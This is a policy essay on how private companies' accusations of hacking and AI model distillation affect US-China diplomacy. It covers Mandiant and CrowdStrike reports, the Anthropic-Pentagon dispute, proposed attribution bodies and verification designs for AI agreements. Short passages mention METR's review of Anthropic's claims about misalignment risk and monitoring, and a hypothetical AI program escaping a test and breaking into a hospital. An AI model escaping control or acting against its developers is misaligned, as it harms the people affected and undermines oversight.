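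Meta's terms at the time barred military use of Llama, and the company told Reuters that the Chinese researchers had used it without permission. Meta could not monitor them, because anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own computers. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use much more easily, as Anthropic could with the companies it accused of distillation. In principle, the supplier of a military AI system could see more of how an army uses it than any outside investigator.

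Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a government is unlikely to allow that. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a possible threat to military systems.

Anthropic challenged the designation, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company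 for its speech. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument has some merit. An army that relies on a model during a war cannot let the supplier change it or switch off a function because the supplier disapproves of a mission. The United States banned Kaspersky's software partly for similar reasons, though in that case it feared influence from Moscow.

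The rulings concern separate designations, so both could survive. A company would then have some protection when it argues in public for limits on military AI, but could lose government work for having the technical means to enforce them. Monitoring is a less clear case, because reading a customer's requests does not alter the model, and a court might well treat a read-only record differently. But a company that hosts a model can usually both read requests and refuse them, so a military customer worried about either ability will probably want to remove both, for instance by running the model on its own closed network.

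A company that could still see how military customers used its system would face further obstacles. Their requests are likely to be classified, so employees who revealed them could go to prison. Anthropic lost government business over the limits it set publicly, and competitors will have noticed. Palo Alto Networks reportedly softened a single word to protect its sales in China, and a supplier with large Pentagon contracts has a stronger motive not to examine its customer closely.

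Even complete records might not answer the question raised in Shenzhen. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank forty buildings by military importance, and aircraft bomb the top five an hour later. The supplier would have the request and the ranking but would not know whether the officer checked the five buildings against other intelligence or forwarded the list without reading it.

AI companies can also see more of some countries' military use than others'. Chinese AI companies allegedly passed customer requests to Claude, and some of these may have come from the Chinese army. An American company may therefore have seen more of the Chinese army's accidental use of its model than it would be allowed to see of the Pentagon's deliberate use. Any such access was a matter of luck and will not last if Chinese units run Chinese models on their own machines. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish models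 that anyone can download.

A more realistic arrangement would leave the supplier out of the monitoring. A contract could require the military system to record who approved each attack and what they reviewed before approving it, and a government official such as the Pentagon's inspector general could check the records. This might hold American officers to an American rule. But Chinese officials would have to trust the inspector's findings, and no comparable inspector in China publishes findings that Americans could read.

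## Private findings and trust between governments

An accurate finding does little good if it leads the accused government to walk out of negotiations. Companies and American officials have repeatedly accused Chinese hackers and AI developers during or just before talks between Washington and Beijing, so the timing gives some idea of how much harm accusations do. China once broke off talks and cited an accusation as its reason, but that accusation came from American prosecutors, not a company.

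### Accusations and talks from 2013 to 2018

Mandiant published its report on Unit 61398 on 19 February 2013. On 11 March President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, publicly asked China to investigate and stop the theft of business secrets and to discuss rules of conduct. In April the two governments announced a working group on cyber issues, which first met in July.

Other events were also pushing China toward talks, so the dates alone do not show that Mandiant's report brought them about. The New York Times had disclosed in January that Chinese hackers had been inside its network, and Obama had complained about foreign theft of corporate secrets in his State of the Union address a week before Mandiant published. The administration would probably have complained publicly without the report. But because Mandiant had already published a detailed case, Donilon did not have to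 disclose one when he spoke.

It is much clearer why the working group ended. On 19 May 2014, the day American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, China suspended the group, and its foreign ministry cited the charges. Outsiders rarely get better evidence of cause in diplomacy than a same-day response with a stated reason. The charges may still have been an excuse to leave talks that China already found useless, since the talks had become awkward after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's documents began to reveal how widely the NSA spied.

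China had stayed in the talks through 15 months of publicity about the same unit, even though Mandiant had published the name of one of the five officers. The difference in May 2014 was that a government made the accusation and threatened the men with prison.

Private reports had no visible effect on the timetable of the ministerial dialogue that the two governments set up after their September 2015 agreement, though officials may have discussed the reports in the talks themselves. CrowdStrike reported new intrusions on 19 October, and ministers held their first round of talks in early December. They held the second in mid-June 2016, about a week before FireEye published its finding that intrusions had fallen, so the finding cannot have influenced that round. A third round followed in December.

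Criminal charges do not always stop talks either. American prosecutors announced the APT10 case on 20 December 2018, 19 days after Trump and Xi had agreed a 90-day truce in their trade war. China demanded that the United States drop the charges, yet American trade officials were negotiating in Beijing by 7 January. China plausibly kept talking because it had more to lose than in 2014, as the trade talks offered relief from tariffs and the cyber working group had offered very little. But two cases are too few to separate the effect of the stakes from other differences between 2014 and 2018.

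### The AI talks of 2026

In 2026 the accusations and the negotiations overlapped for most of the year.

| Date | Accusation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distillation | |
| 23 April | A White House memo accuses China of industrial-scale copying | |
| 13–15 May | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start an AI dialogue |
| 10 June | Anthropic accuses people linked to Alibaba | |
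| 21 July | | The press reports plans for AI talks in September |
| 8 September | Three American agencies issue their advisory on distillation | |
| 20 September | | Bessent meets the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng |
| 24–26 September | | Trump and Xi meet in Washington, and both sides announce a channel for AI incidents |
| 30 September | OpenAI accuses people working for Moonshot | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

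In May, about three weeks after the White House memo, China and the United States agreed to resume formal talks on AI risks. They had held none since May 2024, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue*. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that Beijing had its own dispute, having blocked Meta's purchase of an AI tool with Chinese founders. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation of the agreement on 19 May.

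Officials had planned the September talks weeks before the advisory of 8 September, so the advisory did not prompt them. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that the two sides wanted to meet before Xi's visit on 24 September.

The advisory did not stop the talks either. China's foreign ministry called the accusations smears but, in the same reply, urged the two countries to strengthen cooperation. On the day of the advisory, Bessent, one of the main American negotiators, told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as ABC News reported. Twelve days later he met He Lifeng in New York for talks that CNA's *Top US, Chinese economic officials meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) described as preparing possible agreements on trade and AI. According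 to Lonergan, American officials used that meeting to propose a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed at their summit on a communication channel for AI incidents, an AI dialogue in November and a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

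It is harder to tell what harm the accusations did. In July Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the summit's agenda, but none of the agreements Wu describes deals with copying models. The advisory may have made China less willing to discuss the subject, but China may also have refused from the start, or American officials may have preferred to keep it out of talks on safety. Neither government has published the proposals it dropped.

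The September agreements were also easy to reach despite the accusations, because they required little of either side. Lonergan notes that they include no enforcement or verification and describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

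Such a channel could help governments use private evidence to calm a dispute. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI program from an Arden laboratory escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital in Belmar. The hospital's security company would see an intrusion from Arden and might well publicly report it as an attack. If Arden's government had warned Belmar within hours and supplied the program's records, the company could compare them with the hospital's logs. A match would support Arden's explanation, so Belmar would not have to rely on Arden's word alone.

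### What a private report lets each government do

The legal scholar Eichensehr argues in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019) that private attributions add to the public evidence without exposing a government's secret sources. American intelligence chiefs used them this way in 2016 and 2017, when they cited private experts as the public source for the claim that Chinese hacking had continued.

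A private report also makes it easier for a government to stay silent. Eichensehr points out that a government that accuses another comes under pressure to follow up with sanctions, charges or cyber operations, which nobody expects of a company. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen millions of its personnel records. American officials were slow to accuse China formally, partly because they would gladly have done the same. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," said James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. CrowdStrike blamed China, reportedly using technical information from the US government, so the public heard the accusation without any official having to defend it or act on it.

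Arrangements like this give the accused state good reason to be suspicious. Eichensehr calls the problem "accountability confusion", because outsiders cannot tell how far a nominally private report is official. She cites press reporting that at least six companies, including FireEye and Microsoft, had warned the US government before publishing attributions. She also cites a book by the journalist Shane Harris, which reports that the government gave Mandiant information used in the report on Unit 61398. Mandiant had stressed that its conclusions used only unclassified information. Both accounts could be accurate because governments also hold unclassified information, so the company's assurance did not rule out official help.

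An accused government can say that a company is seeking publicity or that it is working for a hostile state. These objections are somewhat inconsistent, because a company that publishes whatever sells would serve a state poorly, but a foreign ministry needs only one objection that its own public will accept. CVERC made the second objection in 2024, when it alleged that American pressure had made the security company ThreatMon change its report. The allegation lacked good evidence, but the known contacts between American companies and agencies made it easier to believe.

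The timing of private reports can cause trouble even when nobody doubts their findings. Companies publish when it suits their research and marketing, and Eichensehr warns that this can disrupt diplomacy. CrowdStrike published its October 2015 post while the Obama administration was preparing the first round of the new dialogue. A government can ask a company to wait, but if the company agrees, the government becomes responsible for the timing.

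Eichensehr also predicted a "cyber-CSI effect", named after the television series about forensic science, in which detailed company reports would teach the public to expect more evidence than governments like to release. The accusations of 2026 suggest that the effect is weak. Anthropic and the American agencies published little that outsiders could test, yet politicians and journalists repeated their claims.

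### Proposals for a common attribution body

Several groups have proposed an international body whose findings would be harder to dismiss than a single company's. Eichensehr summarises the best-known plans.

| Proposal | Members | How it would reach a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 2014 | States only | Governments agree on who was responsible, then settle disputes through a formal process |
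| Microsoft, 2016 | Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | Technical experts examine the evidence, in a body modelled on the IAEA |
| RAND, an American research organisation, 2017 | Technical and policy experts, with no states | Experts investigate when a victim asks, and publish the results |
| University of Washington, 2017 | Companies, industry experts and independent academics | Experts investigate and review, then member companies vote |

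Microsoft's comparison of an attribution body with the IAEA is weaker than it looks, because IAEA inspectors rely on agreements that states have signed, while an attribution body would depend on whatever victims, companies and governments chose to give it.

Among proposals for an international body to attribute cyberattacks, RAND's *Stateless Attribution*, which Microsoft commissioned, went furthest in keeping governments out. Excluding them would protect the body from accusations that it speaks for a state, but it would also lose members with their own intelligence and the power to punish. Working only at a victim's request would give the body access to the victim's systems, but it would also let a victim who wants to hide a break-in keep the body away.

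The University of Washington team, mostly students, produced the most detailed plan. Collins, Evans and colleagues, in *Cyberattack Attribution* (2017), studied 14 organisations and nine investigations. The organisations ranged from the IAEA to Greenpeace, and the investigations included the inquiry into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Their body would work roughly as follows:

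1. Evidence arrives in a central store. Whistleblowers can submit files anonymously, and governments can supply versions of intelligence reports with the secret parts removed.
2. A committee of technical and political experts checks whether the evidence is authentic and decides which state, if any, was responsible.
3. A second committee of experts reviews the judgement if somebody asks it to.
4. Company representatives on an executive council approve publication by a supermajority.
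5. The body releases the full report to many news organisations at once, so that no government or newspaper controls it.

Collins and colleagues estimated that this would cost $40 million in the first year and $30 million a year afterwards, and proposed compulsory contributions from the member companies. No donor has publicly committed the money to build either Microsoft's body or RAND's.

The vote is the weakest part of the Washington design. If the threshold were two-thirds, just over a third of the companies could block a finding. If many companies on the council had as much to lose in China as Palo Alto Networks, they could keep China's name out of a report and say that the evidence had not received enough votes. Accusations against the United States would face a similar obstacle, since most of the big threat-intelligence companies are American.

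Collins and colleagues took Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 as their model of high transparency, but outsiders could not repeat the report's grouping of break-ins. An attribution body would need to publish its rules for grouping as well as its evidence.

The proposals failed mainly because the organisations they needed had little reason to join. Governments were unlikely to let a committee make a decision as political as blaming a state. Security companies sell attribution, so pooling evidence would give away part of their product. Collins and colleagues listed seven obstacles, including cooperation among competitors and sharing information with China and Russia. Eichensehr adds that a new body would need time to build its capabilities and credibility.

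The closest thing to a successor is probably the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation. It helps victims of cyberattacks and documents the harm, but mostly leaves others to name the states responsible.

Eichensehr thinks the current uncoordinated way of attributing cyberattacks has advantages that a single body would lose. Her main example is the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. CrowdStrike blamed Russia in June 2016, and other companies soon agreed. The US government followed in October, prosecutors charged Russian officers in July 2018, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued their own statements in October 2018. Each accuser spoke when it was ready, without waiting for the others. Different accusers could also persuade different audiences, and rivals had a reason to expose each other's mistakes.

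She acknowledges that the accusers need to be more diverse, since most of the states that join such statements are American allies. Accusers also need to be able to collect their own evidence, which is usually possible with hacking but not with distillation. Several companies and agencies could collect evidence about the Russian hackers because the group attacked many targets. The best evidence that Alibaba copied Claude is in Anthropic's records. Other companies can report similar behaviour on their own services, but they cannot check Anthropic's evidence unless Anthropic shows it to them.

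### What Anthropic let METR see

Anthropic did open some of its internal records in 2026, though on a different subject. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's claims about safety and the pace of its research.

In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It thought the company's risk report fell well short of ruling the danger out. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published material suggested.

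In November METR followed with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it concluded that AI was probably speeding up the company's research. METR also criticised Anthropic for understating the acceleration in an August risk report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

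These reviews are encouraging because METR publicly criticised Anthropic even though it depended on the company's permission. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish, and can decide whether to invite it back. Readers also have to trust METR's account of the redacted parts.

For an agreement between governments, the redactions would be a bigger problem. Anthropic's reason for them is sensible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But Chinese officials would most need the evidence, and Anthropic would least want to show it to them. The IAEA reduces this problem by letting its inspectors see confidential material while keeping most of it from other states. This works because states have accepted the inspectors as a body, including some from countries they distrust. China has not accepted METR in this way, and no Chinese organisation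 is known to have similar access to a leading American laboratory.

Five days after METR's November assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. As with Mandiant and the 2013 working group, the timing suggests a link, but the public record does not show that the outside finding caused the decision.

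### Designs for AI agreements

Joint technical teams would let each government hear the results from its own experts. A private group has started this kind of work before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, American and Soviet government scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The private project may not have caused the official one, but it showed that Soviet authorities would admit American scientists with instruments.

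China and the United States already have an unofficial channel of this sort for AI. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes a dialogue that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run since October 2019. The dialogue brings experts together to talk, which is much easier to arrange than access to a data centre.

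In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend regular exchanges between specialists on matters such as how to test a model before release, with no bargaining or binding limits. They report that the analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects including model theft, but they consider this too ambitious for now.

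Their caution would make the talks easier to sustain, but a joint team would have no promises to check. Chinese scholars have conditions too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants reciprocal exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, and rejects compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A joint team would meet those conditions better than an American company's report, but it can split along national lines. If the American half found a violation and the Chinese half did not, nobody could break the tie.

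**Neutral laboratories** could settle narrow technical questions, as they do under the treaty banning chemical weapons. The organisation that enforces the treaty sends samples from a suspected attack to at least two approved laboratories, and includes control samples so that the chemists do not know which ones came from the suspected attack. Laboratories must pass regular tests to stay approved.

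The same method would suit a dispute over stolen model weights. Two laboratories in different countries could each receive the disputed model, the alleged original and several unrelated models, all unlabeled. If both picked out the same pair, neither government could easily blame bias. The method would work less well for distillation, since models can give similar answers for innocent reasons. It would not work at all for the Shenzhen promise on military AI, because there would be no sample for a laboratory to test.

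Finding a neutral place may be harder than designing the test. After American officials began restricting its software, Kaspersky moved some of its customers' data to Switzerland and opened a centre in Zurich where outsiders could examine its code. *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Eggenschwiler, 2020) includes the company among nine case studies and concludes that non-state actors have gained real influence over discussions of cyber norms. That influence did not stop the United States from banning Kaspersky's products. A Swiss AI laboratory that depended on American chips or Chinese funding could face similar suspicion.

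Passing private findings to an official body would separate discovering a possible violation from judging it. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, and an intelligence service may well have supplied its information. The IAEA did not have to take the group's word, because its head could ask to see the site. He visited in February 2003 and found Iran building a uranium enrichment plant.

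This is the most promising of the three arrangements for AI, because the accuser's motives matter much less. Epoch AI could report an undeclared data centre, or a security company could report a theft of weights, and inspectors would then check the claim. It also requires the most from governments, because they must give someone the right to inspect. The AI incident channel connects only the two governments, and neither has agreed to let the other investigate.

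An intermediate step would be to copy the 2015 cyber agreement, in which the United States and China each promised to answer the other's requests for help. The US government could take Anthropic's evidence about Moonshot, remove customers' private details and ask Beijing to examine the company's records. China could refuse, or clear Moonshot without really looking. But Washington would have put a specific question to a specific ministry in writing, and a pattern of unanswered requests would itself be evidence. China could use the same procedure to ask about American companies, and Washington would then have to decide how much to reveal about them.
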